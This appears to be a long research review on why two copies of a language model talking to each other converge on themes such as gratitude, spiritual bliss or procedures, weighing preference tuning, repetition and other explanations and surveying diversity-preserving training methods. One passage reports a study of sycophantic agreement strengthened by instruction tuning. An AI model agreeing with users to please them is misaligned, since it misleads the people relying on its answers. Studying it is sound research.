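GPT-5.2's frameworks and version numbers may fit a reward for being useful, but they don't fit a reward for warmth. In the February survey, published as *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies told to discuss climbing first asked each other about their climbing style, level and goals, and each offered to tailor its advice to the answers. A rater who compares single answers could reasonably prefer one that ends with a practical next step. In a conversation where neither copy really needs help, each offer only leads to another draft.

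Another possible explanation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could teach habits of checking and revising. A preference for agency might also contribute, but a high score for "skills" as the greatest thing ever is weak evidence of what two copies of a model would discuss. Outsiders can't distinguish between these possibilities without OpenAI's reward models and intermediate checkpoints.

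#### Character training

Developers also choose a personality for their models. Scott Alexander argues in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the model generalised from those traits to a character who is "kind of a hippie". In training text, people with those traits often talk about consciousness and meditation. A tendency to bring up these subjects would be too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it could accumulate when two copies respond to each other. Alexander compares this to asking ChatGPT to copy a photograph hundreds of times, which turns slight distortions into caricature.

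This explanation accounts for the link between warmth and consciousness, which a reward for warmth alone does not. It also gives pretraining a large role, because the model learns to associate the traits with the topic during that stage. Character training and preference tuning may overlap in practice. If an AI judge picks the answer that better fits the intended character, the reward partly depends on that character.

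Anthropic's choices can't be the whole explanation, however. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran self-conversations of 60 messages with six models, each from a different developer, and several converged on spiritual bliss. In a separate survey, the answers of all eight models tested supported the claim that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. Models with quite different training seem able to produce spiritual material. But these are recent models, and some may have been trained on published accounts of Claude's conversations.

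### Testing two reward models on one base

No published study appears to have used a reward model to score self-conversations or to select each reply in a conversation. In the closest test, Shapira and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, but the prompts were separate and did not form a conversation.

A simple version of the missing experiment needs no training. At each turn, an SFT model writes 16 possible replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In control conversations, a program picks a reply at random. If the reward model favours gratitude, the conversations it guides should reach that theme sooner and more often than the controls. Scores are comparable only among replies to the same message, because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

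The fuller version of the experiment tunes two copies of the same SFT model, one with a reward model built from Llama and the other with one built from Gemma. Christian and colleagues have released suitable reward models, trained on the same comparisons. The experimenter would first put their scores on the same scale, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The two tuned models and the original SFT model would then each talk to themselves from 100 unrelated openings.

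If the model tuned on the Gemma-based rewards ended on affection and the other on freedom or personal projects, the reward model would determine the theme. If both ended on gratitude and the SFT model did not, the cause could be a preference that the two reward models share. If all three ended on gratitude, the theme would predate preference tuning. Repeating each tuning run with a different random seed would show how much the endings vary by chance.

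A further run could test whether conversations end in gratitude because the reward model directly rewards thanks. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps tuning from making a behavior more common. In the notation used here, it is β log(m₁/m₀) when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. The experimenter could tune another copy with this penalty subtracted from the score of every reply that expresses thanks. If that copy's conversations still ended in gratitude as often as before, a direct reward for thanking would be an unlikely cause.

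Long conversations pose a practical problem for the version of the experiment that selects among replies. Christian and colleagues trained their reward models on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, and a conversation can exceed that within a few turns. The experimenter would have to show the reward model only the latest messages or train one on longer conversations.

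## Is preference tuning the cause?

The argument that preference tuning makes long conversations converge has four premises:

1. Preference tuning narrows a model's answers.
2. The narrowing favors the same things on many different subjects.
3. A conversation applies that preference at every turn, and the effects add up.
4. Nothing outside the conversation corrects the drift.

Preference tuning is probably one cause of the shared mood, but nobody has shown that it determines the themes. If it were the whole cause, a model trained without it should not converge on the same themes. Preference tuning does narrow answers, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow them more. Several kinds of training can push the narrowed answers in a particular direction, and conversations with no outside input can get stuck even without any tuning.

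### The stage at which answers narrow

The best evidence on the first premise comes from the Olmo 3 checkpoints. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They measured semantic diversity as the average embedding distance among 16 answers to the same prompt.

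The versions belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models are made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
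| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT did nearly all the narrowing. The SFT examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so the answers were probably similar to one another. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO then had little variety left to remove, because both answers in a preference pair were close to what the model would already have written.

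The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. This second round of SFT used answers from a wider range of sources and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level. DPO then lowered it by 23 points, more than a third of the remaining diversity. This is good evidence that preference tuning reduces diversity when a model still has some to lose.

Both lines ended at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines when a model loses variety but not how much it loses in the end. Two lines are weak evidence for that, especially since one started from the other's SFT model.

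The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning need not narrow answers much. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for writing working code kept 88%. But the RL-Zero models are also much less capable. They solved 50–61% of the problems in a test of school mathematics, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model.

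Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test. For stories, which have no correct answer, the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

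The first premise is therefore true but incomplete. A researcher who compared only the base model with the final Think model would blame preference tuning for a loss that mostly happened during SFT. The study also covers only single answers, so it can't show which stage affects the themes a conversation ends on.

### Whether the narrowing has a direction

Answers can become more alike without favoring the same things on every subject. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a preference learned on some subjects spreads to others in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answer choices that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each side of six pairs of values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose that side consistently.

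Dierking and colleagues kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions, including those about work and family. They also increasingly took that side when they answered in their own words. The researchers call this default collapse. It shows that a preference can spread to subjects the training never covered, as the second premise requires.

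The models also became worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer expressed the opposite view, so it was not simply refusing. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama models only on questions about recognizing the opposite view. The models' success at both recognizing that view and following the instruction rose from near zero to over 90%, and they still mostly took the side they had been trained to take when not told otherwise.

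This loss bears on the fourth premise because an instruction is one way to correct a drifting conversation. A system prompt that banned frameworks did not stop copies of GPT-5.2 from building one. This failure looks similar, but nobody has tested whether it has the same cause.

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model all produced both effects, so the study does not show that preference tuning in particular causes them. The training signal was also far more one-sided than ordinary preference data. Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives.

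Agreement is a more realistic example of a direction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The ten early heads with the largest effect on agreement in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The base model already had the mechanism, and later training strengthened it.

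That comparison probably overstates the change, because the study chose the ten heads that were strongest in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the fitted line has a slope of 1.33, which suggests effects grew by about a third. The increase could also have come from SFT.

### Olmo's conversations at each stage

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports self-conversations by 32-billion-parameter Olmo models from several stages of training, usually five per checkpoint. This appears to be the only published experiment of its kind.

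After SFT, the Instruct model's conversations each got stuck at some point between turns 2 and 11, alternating between two empty assistant phrases, such as thanks. Early in the Think model's SFT, the copies repeated bullet points from a safety policy and added one postscript after another. By step 6,000, they were discussing real subjects, but every conversation ended up repeating the same two messages exactly.

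DPO made the conversations more varied. They included a web programming tutorial, a fantasy story whose plot advanced, and ideas for a festival about artificial general intelligence. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations had turned into what the researcher called "pure zen". The final released models had no consistent theme.

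Conversations became richer immediately after preference tuning, which is nearly the reverse of what the simple argument predicts. This is consistent with the finding that DPO narrows answers, since that study compared answers to the same prompt. A model could give similar replies to the same prompt and still be better at moving a conversation forward. The two studies also used models of different sizes.

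File compression gives a rough check on the change. The reader who compressed the survey's transcripts found that those from the larger Think model's SFT checkpoints shrank by factors of 17 to 54. The factor was 16 after DPO and stayed between 15 and 17 during reinforcement learning. But four sets of conversations from a single early SFT checkpoint also ranged from 17 to 54. Those sets may have used different settings, or chance may have a large effect on the factor.

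The "zen" endings are the most interesting result and the least certain. Karouzos and colleagues describe the rewards in Olmo 3's last stage as verifiable, which would mean no rater was rewarding calm. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened a tendency that an earlier stage introduced. The result may also be luck, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

### How small preferences add up

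The third and fourth premises are easier to assess together, because convergence depends on how often conversations leave a theme as well as how often they reach it. Suppose that at each turn, a conversation about something other than gratitude has a 3% chance of moving to it, and a conversation about gratitude has a 1% chance of leaving it. A 3% chance would be hard to notice in a single reply, but after 40 turns, about 60% of conversations that began on other subjects would be about gratitude.

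The table adds two more hypothetical rates: the chance of turning to gratitude is only 0.5% before preference tuning, and the chance of leaving it rises to 10% when someone keeps bringing up new questions.

| Chance of turning to gratitude | Share after 40 turns, nobody intervening | Share after 40 turns, someone raising new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (before tuning) | 15% | 5% |
| 3% (after tuning) | 60% | 23% |

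In this example, both preference tuning (the difference between rows) and the lack of outside input (the difference between columns) contribute to convergence. Tuning adds 45 percentage points when nobody intervenes and 18 when someone does.

Some evidence suggests that a model's tendencies build up over a real conversation. In Ko and Geiping's experiment, each model debated a copy of itself. Replies from different models started out similar and gradually moved apart. But not every tendency grows with repetition. When both copies had neutral roles, each model settled at a typical level of support for the proposition and did not become steadily more extreme.

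The evidence on outside correction is also mixed. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, Bowman said that prompts can steer Claude's conversations away from the bliss state. But he had also written instructions to make conversations end like the "infinite backrooms", online conversations between Claude copies that often read like prophecies of the end of the world. He got almost no such endings, and the bliss state kept appearing. An opening instruction may be too weak to hold for a whole conversation, especially once the copies' own messages outnumber it.

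### Five rival explanations

#### Amplification of any small bias

Scott Alexander's explanation on Astral Codex Ten applies to any slight bias, whatever its source. The best support is the photograph that ChatGPT copied repeatedly, because the distortions accumulated without a conversation partner to thank or agree with. Alexander leaves open whether the bias comes from a developer's deliberate choice or from the training text.

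Under this explanation, the last two premises still hold, but the first two matter less. Preference tuning would be only one possible source of the bias, because a slight bias in a base model could have the same result.

Clara Collier, one of the interviewers in *Claude Finds God*, objected that steady amplification doesn't fit the calm at the end of Claude's conversations.

*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post about possible causes, suggests a way around this problem. The quality that grows during a conversation might be simplicity, self-reference, certainty or resistance to contradiction. A claim like "everything is one" is simple and hard to argue with. A blank message is even simpler and harder to argue with, which would explain the calm. But if these qualities grow whenever two agreeable models talk, copies of GPT-5.2 should also become mystical when they talk to each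 other, and they wrote procedures instead.

#### Self-reinforcing repetition

Repeating a phrase can also make a model more likely to repeat it again. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in the two-step cycles that models fall into when they paraphrase their own paraphrases. They scored each model by how closely a paraphrase matched the one from two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning an exact match. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.86. The models also became more confident in their wording as the rounds went on.

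The cycles persisted when the text was slightly altered. In one test, replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. The cycles also were not specific to one model, since paraphrases written by other models became increasingly predictable to Llama 3 8B.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to paraphrasing being reversible, since the original sentence is always a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. When they also gave the model the previous version and required it to write something different from both versions, the cycle grew to three steps.

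Most conversation is not reversible, since the reply to an answer is rarely the original question. Farewells are nearly reversible, because "goodbye" is a good reply to "goodbye". Repetition therefore explains the loops at the end of many conversations much better than it explains how copies of Claude started discussing cosmic unity.

#### An underspecified assistant

A different explanation starts with the character that chat models play. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the helpful AI assistant began as a kind of science fiction in AI safety research. Developers then trained models to play this character without fully defining it. A model has to fill the gaps with patterns from human writing and its later training, and with its own predictions of what such a character would be like. Anthropic's "persona selection model" similarly holds that the traits of the simulated assistant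 largely determine how the AI behaves.

The gaps would rarely affect an answer about bicycle gears, but they would affect the assistant's reply when another AI asks what it would like to discuss, because the training examples provide few interests or memories to draw on. Fiction and commentary about AI often discuss whether machines are conscious, so this explanation accounts for the theme of consciousness better than a reward for warmth does.

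In the discussion of *the void*, readers disagreed about how much the pretraining text matters. One argued that later training overwhelms its influence, giving a toy example in which extra text about misaligned AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, while later training has a much stronger effect. Another replied that many different characters would give acceptable answers during training, so the pretraining text could still determine which one the model ends up with. This reply is particularly relevant to self-conversation, because ordinary training does little to specify what an assistant should do with another AI and no task.

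#### Reversion to base-model behavior

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* proposes that self-conversation takes models so far from familiar chats that they return to a "base model mode". A long exchange between two assistants is unusual text, and chat training may lose its influence there. In earlier work that Ko and Geiping cite, Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

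The SFT checkpoints that looped fit this idea, since they had the least tuning. But a model that had fully reverted would probably not write thanks as Claude does, or version numbers as GPT-5.2 does. The researcher also thought something more interesting than reversion might be happening.

#### Lack of new input

The simplest alternative explanation is that two copies of a model run out of new things to say. The post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reports that when nothing introduces variety, the models usually elaborate on one idea in increasingly grandiose language. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 start with the nature of consciousness and escalate to "consciousness giggling at itself".

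On this view, ordinary conversations don't get stuck on a few themes because people talk about errands and news, and get interrupted. One reader of the February survey suggested that two people locked in neighboring cells for a month, with nothing to do, would eventually converge on a few themes too. This view does little to explain why the models get stuck on one subject rather than another.

### Testing the predictions

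The explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different behavior in base models, in models tuned on different data, and in conversations with a task.

| Explanation | Base models | Models tuned on different data | Conversations with a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | no shared theme, or a weaker one | themes follow the raters' preferences | the themes appear once the task is done |
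| Any small bias | a theme, if the model has a bias | themes follow the bias, whatever its source | slower convergence |
| Self-reinforcing repetition | loops on many subjects | similar loops on different subjects | loops on the task itself |
| Underspecified assistant | no theme, unless the text presents the speaker as an AI | similar talk about being an AI, unless developers define the character | little effect until the talk turns to the assistant |
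| Reversion to base-model behavior | the same endings as tuned models | similar endings for models with the same base | no effect while the conversation stays familiar |
| Lack of new input | loops or aimless drift | all models get stuck | little convergence while new material keeps coming |

#### Base models

In Maiti and colleagues' study, base models usually fell into loops, but the loops had no shared subject. This is the pattern to expect if the loops come from repetition and a lack of new input. It also fits the possibility that preference tuning supplies the theme but not the loop.

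Two other results suggest that tuning changes the form of the repetition. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning shifts how models process repeated items, from automatic by default to more controlled. In *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, an amateur experiment that fed models their own output, an instruction-tuned model took on roles or goals, while a base model produced unstructured repetition. A search for language about roles or goals found one match in the base model's 20 control runs of 20 cycles each. This fits the idea that the assistant character appears during later training, but stray output from the program had contaminated the runs.

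The telephone-game study gives less support to preference tuning as the cause, since base and tuned models had nearly the same attractors for positivity. In the discussion of *the void*, participants similarly disagreed about how much reinforcement learning increases sycophancy. One cited studies in which models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became only a little more so afterward. Another accepted those studies' findings but argued that reinforcement learning has sometimes had a much larger effect since 2024, for example in an incident at OpenAI.

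The same participant warned that comparisons are confusing for base models trained on text from after about late 2023. Their training data may include many chatbot conversations. If such a model turned to gratitude, preference tuning could still be the cause, because the model could have learned the habit from the output of older, preference-tuned models. A base model trained on earlier text would give a clearer result.

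The most direct way to test the preference-tuning argument would be to start base-model conversations on many unrelated subjects and label their final themes. No published experiment appears to have done this.

#### Models tuned on different data

Claude settled on spirituality and GPT-5.2 on procedures, though both had the same chance to get stuck. This suggests that repetition and lack of input are not complete explanations. Something in the models' training must have determined which theme each settled on. But as Bowman said when he and Fish were interviewed, even successive Claude models differ in their pretraining, their fine-tuning data and the weight of each part, so we can learn little about the origin of the behavior by comparing them.

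The Olmo comparison controls for more differences between models, because the checkpoints in each line share a base model. If reversion were the main cause, the conversations should have ended similarly across checkpoints. Instead, the endings changed from loops to tutorials and fantasy stories, although this comparison had only five conversations per checkpoint.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues found spiritual endings in models from several developers. A single company's raters or character training can't easily explain this. A shared source is a more likely explanation, such as what people write about AI or the preferences that raters at different companies have in common.

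A controlled test could use two models like those Dierking and colleagues trained, both tuned from the same starting point, one toward individualism and the other toward collectivism. Each would talk to itself from the same unrelated openings. If their conversations ended on opposite values, the values learned from single answers would have carried over to long conversations. Running the test with both SFT and DPO versions would show whether preference tuning has a different effect from SFT.

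#### Conversations with a task

Opus 4 reached the spiritual state in about 13% of audits where it had a task or role. The auditor kept sending its own messages, so a lack of new input cannot fully explain the state. The rate was lower than in open-ended conversations, which suggests that a task and an active partner make the state less likely, but the audits also differed from those conversations in many other ways.

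Bowman observed that the copies turn to gratitude and bliss after they have finished with a subject. We would expect this from preference tuning if useful answers outweigh pleasantries until the question is settled, but we would also expect it from any other source of a warm bias.

In the climbing conversations, copies of GPT-5.2 given only the subject ended up repeating one sentence about climbing grades, as self-reinforcing repetition predicts. Copies that were also barred from using the model's usual frameworks stayed on climbing and avoided the loop, even though they received no new material. A lack of input therefore does not always lead to repetition within 30 turns.

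Preference tuning and a lack of new input are the hardest causes to tell apart, because most self-conversations combine the two. A researcher could separate them by running the Olmo checkpoints from before and after DPO on 100 unrelated openings each. A program would insert a new question every five turns in half of the conversations. The researcher would label only the turns just before each question and the matching turns in the other half. If both checkpoints ended on the same themes equally often, DPO would not be the cause, even if the questions changed how often the themes appeared. If the themes were more common after DPO both with and without the questions, a lack of new input could not explain the difference, and preference tuning would have an effect of its own.

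## Do entropy-preserving methods reduce convergence?

Researchers have developed several ways to keep a tuned model's answers varied. If sharpening turns a mild preference into a shared theme, these methods should also make long conversations converge less. They do make separate answers more varied, often with little loss of quality. But the studies that introduced the training methods tested them only on single answers, so their effect on convergence in long conversations is untested. Researchers have tested temperature and verbalized sampling, which work while the model generates text, over many steps or turns. They did not check whether conversations on different subjects end on the same themes.

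### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues, who split the KL penalty into an entropy part and a reference-model part, gave each part its own setting in a method they call soft preference learning:

maximize E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is the average of −log π_ref(y) over those answers, so it is high when the tuned model writes things the reference model rarely would. With α = β, this is the standard objective. The exact solution is

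π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

Raising α weakens the influence of both the reward and the reference model. The table shows the effect on a choice between two answers, A and B, at β = 0.1.

| α | Share of A if 60% of raters prefer it and the reference model is evenly split | Share of A if raters are evenly split and the reference model writes it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 98% | 90% |
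| 0.2 | 88% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |

Raising β in the standard objective would also bring the 98% down, but it would leave the 90% where it was.

The solution is equivalent to applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers from the standard tuned model. This makes the answers' probabilities more equal without changing their order. Ordinary temperature rescales the odds at each token separately, which can make a bad answer more likely than a good one.

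Slocum and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same comparisons with DPO and with their own method, soft preference learning, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They used three measures of quality and three of variety, and compared the trade-off across all nine pairings. Soft preference learning had a better trade-off than DPO with raised temperature in all nine, and in six it beat every other sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as variety rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, even at a whole-answer temperature of 11, whereas DPO's answers did at ordinary temperatures above about 1.5.

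### Training on rare but good answers

A developer can also keep the training objective and change which answers are compared. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write many answers to each prompt and a reward model score them. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Their method instead prefers the most unusual of the high-scoring answers and rejects the most common of the low-scoring ones. A threshold sets how far below the top score an answer can be and still count as high-scoring. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the other answers, or because another model judges it to be different.

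In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented 10,000 people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. It used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average across the three attributes, 24% of the original model's values were unique. DPO on freshly generated answers lowered this to 8.5%, while the same kind of training with diverse preference pairs raised it to 54%. A reward model gave all three models similar quality scores.

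In another test, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. At one threshold, the diverse model used 75% more unique words than the DPO model, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times and "global" 10. The diverse model's lists contained 58 different words, but many of the new ones, such as "omniscient", "prophecy", "mystical", "ethereal" and "transcendent", suggest the same kind of story.

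### Changing the rewards

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues correct the reference model's imbalance among good answers by paying more for those it seldom gives. According to the exact solution, two answers become equally likely when

r(A) + β log π_ref(A) = r(B) + β log π_ref(B).

Their method picks a good answer that is common under the reference model and raises the rewards of rarer good answers until this equation holds. In the earlier example of two correct methods in a 9-to-1 ratio, the rarer one needs a bonus of β ln 9, or about 0.22 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and reported more variety with no loss of quality.

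Inverse probability scaling, the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the fraction of recent attempts with the same outcome. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and 12 succeed with a common method, two succeed with a rare one and two fail. If a success is normally worth 1, each common success now receives 16/12, or about 1.33, and each rare success receives 8. Both methods receive a total of 16, so the common method no longer gets more total reward for occurring more often. A cap on the multiplier keeps one lucky success from dominating an update.

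The study tested this on puzzles with many valid solutions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's samples covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid logic programs. With inverse probability scaling, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives unlikely answers a larger reward if they are correct and a larger penalty if they are incorrect. This spreads probability over the correct answers without encouraging new kinds of mistakes. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the success rate on a single attempt by 0.2–2.9% and over 64 attempts by 0.5–6.7%.

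They also tested a plain entropy bonus, which rewards variety among all answers, right or wrong. Its effect depended on how many correct solutions a problem had. On logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions, it lowered the success rate over eight attempts by 9%. On an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7 solutions, it raised the rate by 3.4%. By this reasoning, an entropy bonus should help in an aimless conversation, which has a huge number of acceptable replies.

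A related method from d'Aliberti and colleagues keeps one example of each distinct correct solution the model has found and trains on all of them equally, so a solution stays in the training data even if the model stops producing it. This improved accuracy and variety on their benchmark.

Most of these reward methods require a program that can check whether an answer is correct, and some also require a way to tell whether two answers are the same solution, but conversation has neither. A developer could instead use a judge that labels themes, run 16 conversations from different openings, and divide each conversation's reward by the number that ended on the same theme. That would target convergence directly, but the model might learn to change the subject for no reason, and any mistakes in the judge's labels would affect its training.

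### Matching a target population

A model's answers can be too varied, and for some tasks people's answers show how much variety is right. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model with people by dividing the probability that two of the model's answers to a question match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

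The remedy is ordinary SFT on answers from the target population. The study proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the population's distribution, q is the model's, and the logarithm is natural. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. Preference tuning uses the divergence in the opposite direction. KL(p ‖ q) becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that people give, so it penalizes lost variety severely.

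The study tested four small models on three large opinion surveys. Before tuning, three of them had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller datasets could make the ratio worse, and the model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. The method also worked on code, where two of the models began with more variety than human programmers and became less varied.

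These results were again for single answers, and fine-tuning for conversation has been less encouraging. *DIAL* (2025) trained models to play the user in multi-turn conversations. Variety of wording improved as the training data grew from 10,000 to 40,000 samples, then declined up to 160,000 as the models learned common patterns at the expense of rare ones. The survey study stopped training early to avoid overfitting, which may explain part of the difference. A developer would also have to choose what kind of conversation the model should match. Transcripts of people with nothing to do and no way to leave are scarce, and a model that matched ordinary human chat might still behave differently with another AI.

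### Temperature and verbalized sampling

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to increase entropy, but it does little against a strong preference. If a single token decides between two answers and the model favors one by 58 to 1, it picks that answer about 98% of the time. At a temperature of 1.4, where Slocum and colleagues' DPO model had started to produce scraps of code, it would still pick that answer 95% of the time. Yun and colleagues also found that models kept giving similar answers to open-ended prompts at high temperatures. In Lanchantin and colleagues' test with invented people, quality dropped sharply before the temperature was high enough to fix the skewed names. D'Aliberti and colleagues had more success, since higher temperatures sometimes revealed additional solutions to their puzzles, though with some loss of accuracy.

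In the telephone-game study, which ran over many steps, a higher temperature strengthened the smaller Llama 3's attraction in two of three tasks, the opposite of the hoped-for effect.

Drawing more answers at the same temperature adds little variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to color 128 graphs, eight times each, every answer was correct, but the eight answers for each graph contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. On similar problems, even 512 attempts missed most of the known solutions.

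#### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke, and a program picks one. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the method, argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. On their account, asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, while asking for a distribution produces a spread of jokes similar to the one the model learned in pretraining.

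Each of the three times a model was asked for one story opening with "Without a goodbye," it wrote about a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems at each stage of Tülu 3's training. The base model scored 45%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed near 30%. Human raters also saw more variety with verbalized sampling, though for jokes most of the gain came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities. On a four-point scale, they rated the variety of pairs of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the model wrote five jokes without probabilities, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.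 The probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

The method takes more computation because the model writes several answers for each one it uses. The basic version also lowered quality in smaller models. Larger models lost less quality, and their gain in variety was 1.5 to 2 times that of smaller models.

#### A test over many turns

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in conversations, using a collection of dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and the model under test played the other person, with a persona matched to the original participant. At each turn the model wrote several possible replies, and a program picked one, either at random or according to the stated probabilities.

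With verbalized sampling, simulated donors gave amounts closer to what people had given than they did with ordinary prompts. GPT-4.1 with this method did about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the human dialogues. The simulated donors also resisted and changed their minds more, and their replies used more varied words and ideas, but they still wrote in a more complicated style than people do.

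The test is limited evidence about convergence. The measure of varied ideas compares one speaker's replies within a dialogue, and these could differ even if every dialogue ended the same way. Donations do compare endings, so they are a better sign that the method can make endings more varied. But every dialogue had the same subject, a clear goal and a detailed persona, none of which are present when two copies of Claude talk with complete freedom.

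*SafeTalkCoach* (2026) simulates conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. It is based on the view that variety in single responses, including from verbalized sampling, isn't enough to make whole dialogues varied, so it also varies the scenarios and how the speakers behave. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) addresses the same problem by generating varied expert conversations with generative flow networks, which learn to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward.

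### A hundred wordings of one theme

Methods that raise entropy can all fail to make a model's themes more varied, because entropy also rises when the model expresses the same theme in more ways. A model that always thanks the other speaker, but has a hundred equally likely ways of doing so, produces replies with 6.6 bits of entropy and only one theme. A model that chooses evenly among four subjects, with one fixed sentence for each, produces replies with only 2 bits of entropy, but a reader would find them much less monotonous.

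If each reply has one theme, the total splits exactly:

entropy of replies = entropy of themes + average entropy of wording within a theme.

A bonus for the total can be earned through either term, and rewording is usually easier than finding a new subject.

Flattening can even make themes less varied. Suppose a model writes about gratitude 60% of the time, in 100 equally likely wordings, and about gardening 40% of the time, in four equally likely wordings. A whole-answer temperature of 2 replaces each reply's probability with its square root and rescales. Gratitude's share rises to 86%, because flattening makes rare replies more likely and each gratitude wording was rare. The entropy of the replies rises from 5.8 to 6.6 bits, while the entropy of the themes falls from 0.97 to 0.59 bits.

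GX-Chen and colleagues' correction would have a larger effect if it applied to each wording separately. If all 104 replies were equally good, it would make them equally likely, and replies about gratitude would have 96% of the total probability.

The same flattening has the opposite effect on a stock phrase, lowering the probability of the fixed thank-you in the earlier example from 10% to 3.4%. Entropy-preserving methods should therefore work best against set phrases such as farewells. They may do little to reduce talk of consciousness, which a model can phrase in many ways.

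*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports a small experiment in which a program learned to move across a grid to either of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one and seven to the other. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and an entropy bonus, the program reached both end points early on, but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. Even a program that used all 42 paths equally often would end there 83% of the time. With inverse probability scaling, which counted end points instead of paths, the program kept visiting both about equally, although it used only a few of the paths to each. If paths are wordings and end points are themes, the entropy bonus failed to preserve the variety of themes, while inverse probability scaling preserved it but lost some variety of wording.

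Slocum and colleagues' results hint at the same gap in language models. At the highest temperatures, the distance between answers' embeddings kept growing, but a model's ratings of how much their content differed began to fall.

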